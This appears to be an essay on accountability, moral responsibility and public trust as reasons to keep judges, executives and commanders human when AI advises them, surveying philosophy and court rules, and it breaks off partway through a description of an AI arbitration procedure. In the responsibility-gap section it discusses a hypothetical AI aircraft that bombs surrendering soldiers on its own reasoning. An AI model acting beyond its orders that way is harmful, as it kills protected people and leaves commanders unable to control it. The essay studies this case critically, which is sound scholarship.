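# Trust and accountability as reasons to keep judges, executives and military commanders human when AI advises them

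## What a decision-maker does and what AI advice changes

Judges, company directors and military commanders hold final authority, the legal power to make the decision that takes effect, such as sending someone to prison, closing a factory or ordering an attack. They have long relied on clerks, consultants and staff officers, and they now rely on AI systems too. AI advice takes the form of a recommendation, ranking, score or draft decision, which they may reject. By autumn 2026, AI systems were drafting rulings, business plans and target lists, and on some tests they followed the rules better than the people they advise. Many courts, company laws and armed forces still require a person to make the final decision. Defenders of this requirement argue that the public would not trust a machine, that someone must bear moral responsibility, and that there must be a person who can be held legally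 accountable.

### The parts of a decision

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial gathers facts about the charge, his criminal record, and whether he has a home and a job. She predicts whether he will come back for his trial and whether he will hurt anyone in the meantime. She weighs his liberty against the risk to other people, chooses between release, release on conditions and jail, and gives reasons for the order. Afterwards she answers for it to an appeal court if the defendant challenges it and, less formally, to the press if he commits a crime while free.

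AI advice covers these parts unevenly. A risk score covers the prediction. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reported that algorithms in some American states recommended criminal sentences and judges determined them. In theory, a score leaves the weighing to the judge, but whoever decides how high a risk must be to be labelled "high" has done some of the weighing before the case reaches court. If a language model also drafts the ruling, it covers the written reasons, and the judge has to ask herself whether she would have decided on those grounds. No software takes over the last part, since any error an appeal court finds is still an error in the judge's order.

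A chief executive considering closing a plant is in a similar position. An AI system can gather the costs, forecast demand, rank the alternatives and write the paper for the board. The executive and the board must still decide how much harm to the town is acceptable for a given saving, and they will answer to shareholders if the forecast is wrong.

For a commander, an AI system may sort sensor data, propose targets and estimate how many civilians are nearby. The commander must still judge whether the system's output is credible and whether the military gain justifies the expected harm, then decide whether to give the order. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* retells the best-known case, from 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air defence forces,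 concluded that a real attack was unlikely, partly because five missiles were so few. He was right, as the system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. The article also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single case, since nobody hears about the occasions when warning systems correctly stayed silent.

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) uses the distinction between questions of fact and questions of judgment to decide what should stay with people. He would give the reading of a cancer test to whichever reader, human or AI, is more accurate, but would keep immigration policy for people because it has no single right answer. He expects many factual tasks to follow the pattern of chess, where a good player with a good computer could for a while beat either alone, until the best computers became stronger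 than such pairs. Some readers of his essay were not persuaded. One pointed out that people used to think of grandmaster chess as exclusively human too, and another that human answers to moral questions depend on whether the person has had lunch. Most decisions also involve both fact and judgment. A bail ruling contains a factual prediction and a judgment about liberty, and an adviser that supplies the prediction can easily influence the judgment.

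### Accountability and the terms near it

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of public bodies in the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may then face consequences. These range from fines and prison to a lost career, and they include the forum's power to block or amend the decision. Consequences need only be possible, but Bovens argues that without that possibility the actor is merely providing information. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" often means little more than "well behaved", and an observer can check whether it is met.

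The definition of accountability excludes transparency, participation and control, which people offer in its place. Publishing a system's error rates is transparency, and it becomes accountability only when a particular body examines them and demands an explanation. Consulting the public beforehand is participation. The power to switch the system off is control, which is broader than accountability because it doesn't require anyone to explain anything.

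If an AI system replaces the actor, part of the accountability relationship survives. The system can produce an explanation, and an appeal court can question its ruling and overturn it. It is harder to identify who is obliged to explain the ruling and to whom the consequences matter. A judge dislikes being reversed, so she writes her next ruling with the appeal court in mind. Bovens counts this kind of anticipation among the uses of accountability. A developer can retrain or withdraw a faulty system, which may correct the fault quite well, but then the developer is accountable rather than the system.

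AI advice also makes the forum's work harder when a person stays in office. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen as saying that accountability involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility. After a bad decision, a forum may now have to work out whether the error came from the model, the data, the purchaser or the person who approved the output. Bovens calls an older version of this difficulty the "problem of many hands", in which policies pass through so many committees and desks that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what.

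Accountability differs from five other terms, including moral responsibility and liability. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a target that an AI system ranked first, and the strike kills civilians. An inquiry holds him accountable if it makes him explain himself and can punish or remove him. He is morally responsible if he deserves blame, whatever the law says, and that depends on what he knew and could have done. Liability is a legal duty to pay, or to be punished, for the harm. It doesn't require moral responsibility, since a state may owe compensation even when nobody behaved badly. A commander may also deserve blame for a strike that no court would punish.

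Trust is people's willingness to rely on a decision-maker. Trustworthiness is whether the decision-maker deserves that trust, and the two can differ widely, as when people trust a confident fraudster. Legitimacy is the right to decide for others. Survey researchers also use the word for people's belief that a decision-maker has that right, since belief is what a survey can measure. A citizen may not trust her local court much because she thinks it is slow and often wrong, but still accept that it has the right to rule on her case.

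### The question from 1976 to 1979

The argument over putting machines in these offices is about fifty years old. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a conversation program whose DOCTOR script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. D'Amato (1977) recounts in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Some psychiatrists proposed turning it into a service that could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

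Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and may even reach correct ones, but he objected that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *The Limits of Computation*). When the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy attacked *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence must stay alien to some human affairs. He also feared that automated therapy would teach patients to see themselves as objects. The Social Science Research Council's entry on the book summarises it as distinguishing deciding, a computation that someone can program, from choosing, which takes judgment. An argument of this kind does not weaken when machines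 score higher, which also makes it difficult to test.

Anthony D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, criticized that weakness a year later. He argued that Weizenbaum ignored costs, because most people could not afford a psychotherapist and their alternative to the computer was no therapy. He also objected that Weizenbaum had not shown that the computer would do harm.

D'Amato then imagined a computer that applied the law. People would still find the facts, for instance through a jury. Researchers would enter the facts and outcome of every past case, and the computer would fit a new case to the old ones using multiple regression, a statistical method for estimating how several factors together relate to an outcome. It would return a positive number if the plaintiff won and a negative one if the defendant did. A score of 0.9 meant an easy case and 0.004 a very close one, and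 a higher court could review any case that scored between -0.05 and 0.05. In cases involving public policy, D'Amato wanted the computer to decide first and a judge to have the last word, which is quite close to present-day AI advice.

He proposed to begin with disputes over procedure, jurisdiction and which state's law applies, where litigation was very expensive and a mistake did limited damage. He thought criminal trials were the worst place to start, partly because a computer bound to the law could never acquit against the law, as a jury can. He acknowledged that precedent would stop developing, leaving reform to legislatures, and that a machine without empathy might produce bizarre results on substantive questions.

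Two of D'Amato's assumptions look weak now. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the law had become completely determinable, but Chen and colleagues reply that it has not and probably will not. He also held that a computer has no bias unless someone programs it in, but his machine would learn from past rulings. If earlier judges had favoured one kind of litigant, the machine could favour them too, using any recorded fact that correlates with being that kind of litigant.

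The third document is a single page from a training presentation, supposedly made at IBM in 1979. Its first line reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and the second concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The evidence for its origin is thin. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, whose author said that it came from internal IBM training. By one account, someone found the page among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and an IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy. The page may still be genuine, since branch offices apparently often made material that nobody archived, but the evidence only supports describing it as "attributed to IBM".

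The slide's conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. But a manager who hands a decision to a computer could still answer for handing it over.

### Three reasons and the objections to them

Public trust matters in practice for courts, since people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. In two experiments with a large American sample, Chen and colleagues found that participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than proceedings before an AI judge. The main objection to relying on this human-AI fairness gap is that it can shrink. In the same experiments, participants rated an AI judge that held a hearing about as fair as a human judge who held none. An exploratory analysis also tied the gap more to beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than to whether the litigant had a voice. If that is right, public distrust reflects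 what people now believe about the machines' performance, and better evidence could change it.

The argument from moral responsibility is that a person should be responsible for a grave decision. In a 1972 passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum worried that once computers decide, no human is responsible for "what the machine says" and nobody has a basis for challenging it. Critics can reply that holding an office does not make a person responsible. Berry observes that many systems built to support people's judgment now work in ways their users do not understand. Someone who approves a recommendation they cannot assess is a poor target for blame. The result may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, even though a human approved the decision.

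The slide's reason is legal accountability, meaning that courts, regulators and tribunals need someone who can explain a decision and suffer for a bad one. The objection is that this someone need not be the person who decides, or a person at all. Bovens allows the actor to be an organisation, and most Western countries accept corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law, so a company that lets software decide can still be held liable. The objection is weaker when the state decides. When Bovens wrote, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted the criminal liability of both central and local government. Where that immunity holds, nobody can prosecute the court or the army itself, so criminal punishment has to fall on individuals.

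### The order in which to decide

A legislature, court, board or defence ministry deciding whether to keep a human in a particular office first has to ask whether anyone must answer personally for the decision, and in which of the senses above. It then has to look at what the law already demands of that office, because a judge's duties to the parties, a director's duties to the company and a commander's responsibility for the use of force leave different amounts of room for delegation.

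This raises the empirical questions of whether the public would accept an AI decision in that setting, and whether the person's decisions are more or less accurate than the AI's advice. Accuracy matters because someone is worse off when an office-holder overrides good advice.

An institution that keeps a human in one of these roles must make sure that person really decides, with the time, information and standing to reject the AI's advice. Otherwise, approval becomes a routine that no longer affects the outcome. The institution should set rules for assigning blame and liability before the first serious error. It will also need to say what evidence would lead it to hand over authority as the systems improve, and decide how much to rely on forecasts that people will keep these roles however good the systems become.

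## Asking whether a person must answer for the decision

An institution that wants a person to answer for a decision has to know whether anyone fairly can. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that machines that learn can cause harms for which nobody is responsible. Their shared argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough knowledge of what caused it and enough control over it.
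2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it will do.
3. The person who puts the machine to use cannot do so either.
4. Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish the machine.
5. Some harms therefore have no responsible person behind them.

Sparrow adds the moral premise that armies may not use a weapon if nobody can answer for the deaths it causes. He concludes that it would be wrong to deploy highly autonomous weapons.

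### Control over a machine that learns

Matthias illustrates the need for control with a candle. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A user learns what to expect from a product from its instructions, even unwritten ones, and by using it he accepts responsibility for what it normally does.

Learning makes it harder to draw that line. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can find a faulty line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights. Nobody can read its rules off those weights, so engineers have to infer its behaviour by testing it. If the system also goes on learning in use, its behaviour changes after the tests, and because it learns by trial and error, some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias imagines an adaptive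 lift system that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall to a minimum, but it could not have predicted this failure.

Matthias argues that having an expert check each output is an impossible remedy when the machine has more information than the expert or works too fast to follow. He also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist, which would not be needed if a pathologist were there to check it. This second objection is weaker in a courtroom, where the judge is present anyway, although the system may still have more information about the risk than she does.

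The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery. If a developer freezes a bail score before selling it, the court can test it on past cases and learn roughly how often it errs. Matthias does not think this helps, because knowing the error rate does not rule out an error in a particular case. But the court still seems responsible for using the score, just as a driver who knows that her brakes fail once in a hundred stops is responsible for driving the car, even though she cannot predict which stop will go wrong.

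### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow uses a single case to consider who might be to blame. An AI-directed aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing malfunctions, and its orders are clear. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

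If the programmers warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for what the system does after it has learned from experience would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more plausible person to hold responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and is responsible if it does, and Sparrow agrees that existing weapons are similar enough for the same rule to apply. He objects to extending the rule to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence the weapon's actions without determining them. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not understand enough to deserve punishment, while the adults who send them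 into battle do not fully control them.

Sparrow argues that docking a machine's wages, restraining it or destroying it would not be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could make people feel sympathy or remorse. If it could suffer like that, an army would have to care about its destruction as much as about a soldier's death, and would lose its main reason for using machines. Cogley disputes this argument, which he calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*.

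Sparrow argues that respect for an enemy requires, at a minimum, that someone accept responsibility for killing him. He adds that the victim's relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why that person acted. He also warns that if investigators cannot identify culprits, nobody can prosecute war crimes, and wars will become more brutal. Lawyers separately dispute whether the law of war contains such a gap in responsibility.

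Sparrow mostly discusses machines that act alone, but he also considers AI advice. He thinks that, in the short to medium term, requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem of who is responsible, until combat becomes too fast for human approval. Even before then, a fighter pilot may depend on a display in which an AI has already labelled each aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear whether he is responsible for the death. The same doubt applies to a judge who relies on a risk score.

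### Wanting someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) distinguishes victims' desire for compensation after a harm from most people's desire to see a wrongdoer get the punishment he deserves. Danaher's retribution gap arises when people look for someone who deserves punishment and no such person exists.

He draws on psychology and anthropology to support the claim about what people want. All known societies have practices of blame and punishment, and people in experiments punish those who break a group's norms even at a loss to themselves. They tend to punish according to how blameworthy the offender is, even if they say they favour deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to blame.

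Blaming the robot makes little sense because it lacks the mental capacities that blame requires. Its programmers did not intend the harm or recklessly ignore a risk they knew of, and on a large team no individual controlled the final product. Blaming the company may not satisfy people either. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers and chief executives to suffer, and did not think fining or dissolving the banks was enough.

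Danaher expects the gap to lead people to pick scapegoats and lose respect for a legal system that punishes nobody, but he is not arguing against robots. He limits the gap to highly independent machines. A remotely piloted drone creates no gap, because its operator controls it and can deserve blame for what it does.

This limit matters when a person decides with AI advice. If a judge or commander understands the advice and is free to reject it, there is no retribution gap. One who cannot tell good advice from bad gives angry people someone to blame but does not deserve their anger, which makes her the kind of scapegoat Danaher fears. His argument therefore supports human authority only where the human has real control.

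### Replies to the gap arguments

The most direct reply is that whoever chooses to rely on a machine is responsible for that choice. MacIntosh (2017) observes that morality and law already deal with deputies whom nobody directly controls, and finds little philosophically new about robot deputies except the question of when their technical limits make using them irresponsible. An employer answers for whom she hires and how she supervises them. An official who buys a bail-scoring tool and never tests it on local cases is to blame for failing to test it, even if she could not have foreseen which defendant it would harm.

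This reply softens Sparrow's dilemma. It would be unfair to convict a commander of a massacre he neither ordered nor expected, but he can fairly be blamed for deploying a weapon that nobody had tested for how it behaves towards surrendering troops. He deserves less blame for careless deployment than for murder, so the blame may still look too small for the harm. Danaher counts that shortfall as part of the gap, but it also exists for ordinary negligence, where a moment's inattention can kill several people.

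In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous robots do. A general who accepts it takes on a duty to explain the robots' actions, and to resign if things go badly. It is less clear that he deserves blame for those actions, because a person can accept the penalty for an offence he did not commit, as a father does when he pays his son's fine.

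Sometimes a machine will fail even though everyone chose carefully, and then nobody is to blame. But Matthias accepts the same result for older technology. In one example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, when it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias holds that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. Careful judges also make blameless errors, as when they refuse bail to people who would have come back for trial. A critic who thinks the machine's blameless errors are worse needs a further reason, which could be that one model can repeat the same error in thousands of cases. But monitoring can catch repeated errors, and an institution that does not monitor is at fault.

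Many apparent gaps in accountability arise because an institution never gave anyone the relevant duty. Suppose a court assumes that the developer checks the accuracy of its bail score every year, while the developer assumes that the court does. An inquiry will find that nobody broke a rule. This is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands. If the court had put one official in charge of testing and another in charge of correcting records, the inquiry could have asked each of them what they did. But assigning a duty does not give an official control. If she must monitor a system she has no access to, she can be blamed for failures she had no way to detect.

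Compensation does not require a culprit. Under strict liability a party pays for a harm without proof of fault, and under vicarious liability one party pays for what another did. Danaher thinks that such rules, or a public insurance fund, could fill the compensation gaps that robots create. That possibility is a serious objection to the legal argument for human office-holders, because a fund can pay a wrongly jailed defendant whether a judge or a machine jailed him. But compensation does not satisfy the wish for punishment. Danaher considers making senior managers answer for all their companies' robots, as commanders answer for troops, but he warns that this could punish people who do not deserve it and discourage useful products such as safer cars.

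Some people may think that certain gaps should stay open. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) casts doubt on the intuitions behind retribution by explaining where they come from. Danaher himself sees an opening for reformers who want criminal law to be based more on reducing harm and less on desert. A gap could also spare the office-holder. A commander who has to choose which of two platoons to send on a mission that few will survive may carry that choice for the rest of his life, however well he makes it. He would not have to if a machine chose. But the soldiers' relatives may find it worse to hear that nobody decided on their son's death than to hear that somebody did and can explain why.

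Together, the replies show that institutions can avoid most gaps if they assign duties and test the systems they buy. They do not show that an office-holder must be human, because if the official who adopts a system can answer for it, she can do so whether or not another person signs each decision.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that those who judge should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. This defence of human judgment does not depend on finding someone to blame. A juror who convicts her neighbour knows that another jury could one day convict her. They argue that this gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. An AI judge never risks going to jail under its own rulings. They conclude that the legal system will be ready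 for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

Like Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges, this reason would still hold if machines became better judges by every practical measure. The main example, and the best one, is the criminal jury. Jurors come from the public and return to it after the trial. A professional judge stays on the bench for years and is unlikely ever to need bail. She is formally subject to the same law, but a defendant may reasonably doubt that she can picture herself in his place.

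*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves further ends, and that AI judges may achieve those ends without it. One such end might be restraint. Human judges have a reason not to be cruel if the same rules could be turned on them, but that reason may not be needed for a machine that gains nothing from cruelty. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) goes further and argues that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems can make a society freer and more equal, because fewer people are then subject to the will of another person. For example, a defendant would no longer be subject to a judge's mood.

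A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), connects the idea to mercy. It claims that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (UConn School of Law, 2026), a summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave in February 2026, claims more cautiously that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice. Its reason is that mercy is undeserved by definition and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

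Mercy and accountability are hard to combine as reasons for keeping judges human. If legal rules do not fully explain a merciful ruling, the judge cannot fully justify it to an appeal court. The defendant who receives mercy will not complain, but the next one, who does not, may ask why, and the judge may have no good answer.

Role-reversibility applies to companies only to a limited extent. An executive who closes a plant does not face a similar closure in her own home town, and her power over the workers comes from ownership and contracts, not from being a citizen who judges another under a shared law. The idea fits better when she decides whether to dismiss someone for misconduct, because the board could dismiss her under similar rules.

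The argument from reversible roles applies only partly to armies. A commander who disciplines a soldier is subject to military law too, so their roles are reversible. When he orders an attack on enemy troops near him, there is a rough reciprocity because they may also be trying to kill him. That reciprocity is absent if he commands from another continent or if the attack endangers civilians, who pose no threat to him. For decisions about targets, Sparrow's claim that victims and their families deserve a responsible person is the better argument.

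### When the office-holder cannot explain the advice

Keeping a human in office adds least when that person cannot explain the AI's recommendation. Judges have long relied on experts whose work they could not repeat, such as DNA analysts, but lawyers can cross-examine an analyst. If an AI gives a score without an explanation, the judge's only reason for refusing bail may be that the score was high.

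The judge may still be able to explain why she trusts the tool by telling the appeal court what the score predicts, how often it is wrong, and whether anyone has tested it on defendants like this one. Those are proper reasons for relying on it, although they don't explain to the defendant the decision in his particular case. She can also consider facts the system never received, such as his sister's offer to drive him to court. If she does neither, she only signs the decision and takes the blame if it is wrong.

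An AI might answer for its own decisions, since a language model can write reasons for a ruling. Those reasons may not match the process that produced the ruling, but the same is true of a judge's written reasons. Matthias remarks that people cannot look into one another's heads, so they use examinations and psychological tests to infer what others know. A machine is easier to examine in one respect, because an auditor can run the same bail case a thousand times and change one fact each time, which is impossible with a judge.

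An AI meets much of Bovens's definition of accountability if it gives reasons, auditors can test it and engineers can correct it. But the definition also requires a duty to explain and the possibility of facing consequences, which only the people who run the AI can have. If an AI makes the decision alone, the law should hold the agency that runs it accountable and name an official there who must appear before the body that reviews the decision.

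### A wrongful refusal of bail

A wrongful refusal of bail is hard to prove, because a man in jail cannot show that he would have come back for his trial. A clear mistake makes the comparison easier. Suppose a court clerk records a missed hearing against the wrong man. When that man is later charged with burglary, the court refuses him bail because of the entry, and he spends three weeks in jail and loses his job.

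If a judge decides alone, she says in court that she is refusing bail because the defendant missed a hearing. His lawyer can object immediately, or obtain the old file and appeal. The appeal court can see what she relied on and reverse her. She will be embarrassed, but she is unlikely to suffer anything worse for trusting an official record.

When an AI advises the judge, the result depends on whether the system is open, meaning that the defence and the appeal court can see the inputs and rerun the case. If it is closed, the judge can say that the defendant's risk score was high but may never learn that a false record of a missed hearing raised it. His lawyer can ask her why she trusted the score, but not why it was high. The appeal court can decide whether she was entitled to rely on the score, which is a narrower question than whether he was dangerous. If the system is open, the lawyer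 can see the false record among the inputs and ask for a new score without it.

If the AI alone decides whether to release a defendant, an open system can show that it would have released him if he had not missed a hearing. That is more precise than a judge's recollection of what persuaded her. But nobody has explained why that level of risk justified jail, because whoever set the threshold is not in the courtroom. A closed system gives him no reasons for the refusal, so the appeal court has to start again from the facts.

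The table scores each arrangement on the four parts of accountability, with 2 for fully present, 1 for partly present and 0 for absent. The scores are rough, and someone who weighs the example differently could change several by a point.

| Who decides | Explanation | Questioning | Judgment | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge with a closed system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
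| Judge with an open system | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Closed AI alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open AI alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For this kind of error, a judge using a closed system does slightly worse than an open AI system without a judge, and access to the system matters about as much as having a person in charge. Requiring a human signature while letting the vendor keep the inputs secret is therefore poor policy for a legislature.

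All five arrangements score the same for consequences, which is a problem for the view that judges must be human so that someone can suffer for a mistake. The main consequence of an honest error is that the appeal court reverses the order, and it can reverse a machine's order too. Reversing a machine's order may even do more good, because engineers can correct the fault for every later defendant. The clerk who made the false entry can face discipline in all five arrangements.

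The consequences of having a judge or an AI decide differ more when the refusal to release the man was dishonest. If the judge took a bribe to keep him in jail, a prosecutor can charge her, and other judges will notice. If someone tampered with an AI that decides alone, the prosecutor first has to find that person, who may work for the court, the vendor or neither.

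## Judges: what must stay human and what courts let AI do

Few courts would be free to let an AI decide bail alone, however open the system is. Lawmakers and senior judges have mostly written rules that let AI help with a ruling but require a person to make it. The rules differ on how much help is acceptable and on whether a judge may look at a risk score at all.

### What the rules reserve for a person

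The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Recital 61 says that AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose but is not itself binding. Annex III, which is binding, lists as high-risk any system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in out-of-court dispute resolution, but not purely administrative tools such as software that removes names from judgments.

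The EU AI Act lets a court use a high-risk system if the system and the people who run it meet certain requirements, including human oversight under article 14. The Act regulates AI that advises courts, but no article explicitly bans AI judges. National constitutions are a firmer obstacle to AI judges. Article 92 of Germany's Basic Law, for example, entrusts judicial power to the judges.

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in her 2025 report to the General Assembly that access to a human judge should be treated as part of the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. Her report doesn't bind states, but a defendant's lawyer could cite it.

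The best-known American precedent is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

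The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They must also give reasons other than the score that would be enough to support the sentence. The court required any report containing the scores to carry a warning to judges that the method was secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about how it treated minority offenders.

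This rule is difficult to enforce. A long criminal record raises the score and is also a legitimate reason for a long sentence, so a judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find other grounds for it. An appeal court can check that she wrote those grounds down, but it cannot find out whether she would have passed the same sentence without the score.

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would ban such scores in every court and tribunal in the country. Regulation 4 makes AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority". Regulation 20 prohibits courts from using AI to score flight risk, the likelihood of reoffending, eligibility for bail or the credibility of a witness, and from reaching any judgment or finding "solely on the basis of AI-generated information, data, or analysis". No authority may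 relax these prohibitions. The Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) points out that an outright ban avoids the long American argument over COMPAS, while the European approach of attaching duties to high-risk systems does not.

Regulation 16 of the draft creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption of AI, and a court that refuses a tool must record its reasons. With approval, courts may use AI for transcription, translation, legal research, summaries and scheduling. Even scheduling matters, because software that ranks urgent cases affects who waits in jail for a hearing.

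Regulation 8 places accountability for an AI-assisted decision "exclusively upon such officer", meaning the official who made it. A judge could not excuse a plainly wrong ruling by pointing to the AI's output, its opacity or a hallucination (plausible text that a model has invented). This answers Bovens's problem of many hands by making one person responsible in advance. It also risks making a scapegoat of a judge who carefully used an approved tool with a fault she could not have found. But the draft also makes suppliers accountable for the accuracy and fairness of their systems, so an inquiry could pursue both the judge and the supplier.

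Three provisions may weaken these safeguards:

- A judge must take reasonable care to verify AI output, but she may dispense with verification if she records her reasons in writing.
- The ban on deciding "solely" by AI does not catch a judge who reads a draft judgment for two minutes, changes a word and signs it.
- Regulation 20 bans unexplainable systems wherever they may materially affect someone's rights, and the draft defines explainability as a capacity to give an understandable account of how the system reached its output. Language models can write such an account, but nobody can be sure that it is true. A strict reading might therefore exclude the research and summarising tools that regulation 19 permits.

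The regulations are not yet in force. The Supreme Court of India (2026) extended the comment deadline from 20 June to 15 July, and Chief JustSurya Kant still called the regulations a draft in a speech that ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026) reported on 1 October. But Indian judges already face consequences for careless use of AI. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* describes a trial court that relied on precedents an AI had invented. The Supreme Court called this "misconduct" and refused to treat it as an ordinary error of judgment.

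In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, commented on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* how AI helped him with a case about Texas election law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court wrote that AI must not replace legal judgment and that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing it. The trial, if it was the one he meant, had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript, so the temptation to use AI is easy to understand. But judges can satisfy a rule about public perception by not disclosing that they use AI. That would protect trust in the short run and make it impossible for the parties to challenge what the AI contributed.

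### Drafting tools and the AI arbitrator

Courts have gone furthest with repetitive cases. Frankfurt's local court, which handles many claims by airline passengers over delayed flights, worked with IBM on a tool called Frauke. The software extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the parties' documents. After the judge decides the claim, Frauke helps her assemble the judgment from passages used in earlier ones. Because she decides before the software drafts, the draft has less chance to influence her.

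In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, announced a tool that would write first drafts of judgments in drink-driving cases and in cases of assisting fraud, for a judge to revise and finalise. These offences are common and the facts are often similar, but they are still crimes, and a judge who starts from a complete draft has to notice what it leaves out.

China has adopted such tools on a larger scale. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes a national system that finds similar past cases and drafts judgments, alongside regional "robojudges" and prediction tools. Brazil's courts are building their own generative AI, under rules that forbid predicting reoffending from personality traits. American judges have experimented more on their own. One federal appeals judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping"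 under an insurance policy and disclosed this in his opinion, though the answer did not affect the outcome.

Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in February 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge to replace human judges, for small claims or for anything else, and that the public sector had never had such a project. It was interested in automating procedural steps. Estonia is often listed as the country with an AI judge, a story that spread from a 2019 *Wired* article reporting a plan for a robot judge to decide claims of up to €7,000.

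Private arbitration has come closer to an AI that decides. In arbitration the parties agree to let a private person settle their dispute, and courts will usually enforce the award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can settle from documents alone. In the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it promised that people would stay at the centre of every decision. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) sets out the procedure:

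1. Both parties agree to use the system. If either declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. They upload their arguments, exhibits and legal authorities.
3. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either party may object.
4. The AI summarises the case, and the parties check the summary and comment on it.
5. The human arbitrator reviews the summary and the comments, and confirms the structure of the legal analysis.
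6. The AI writes the analysis and a draft award.
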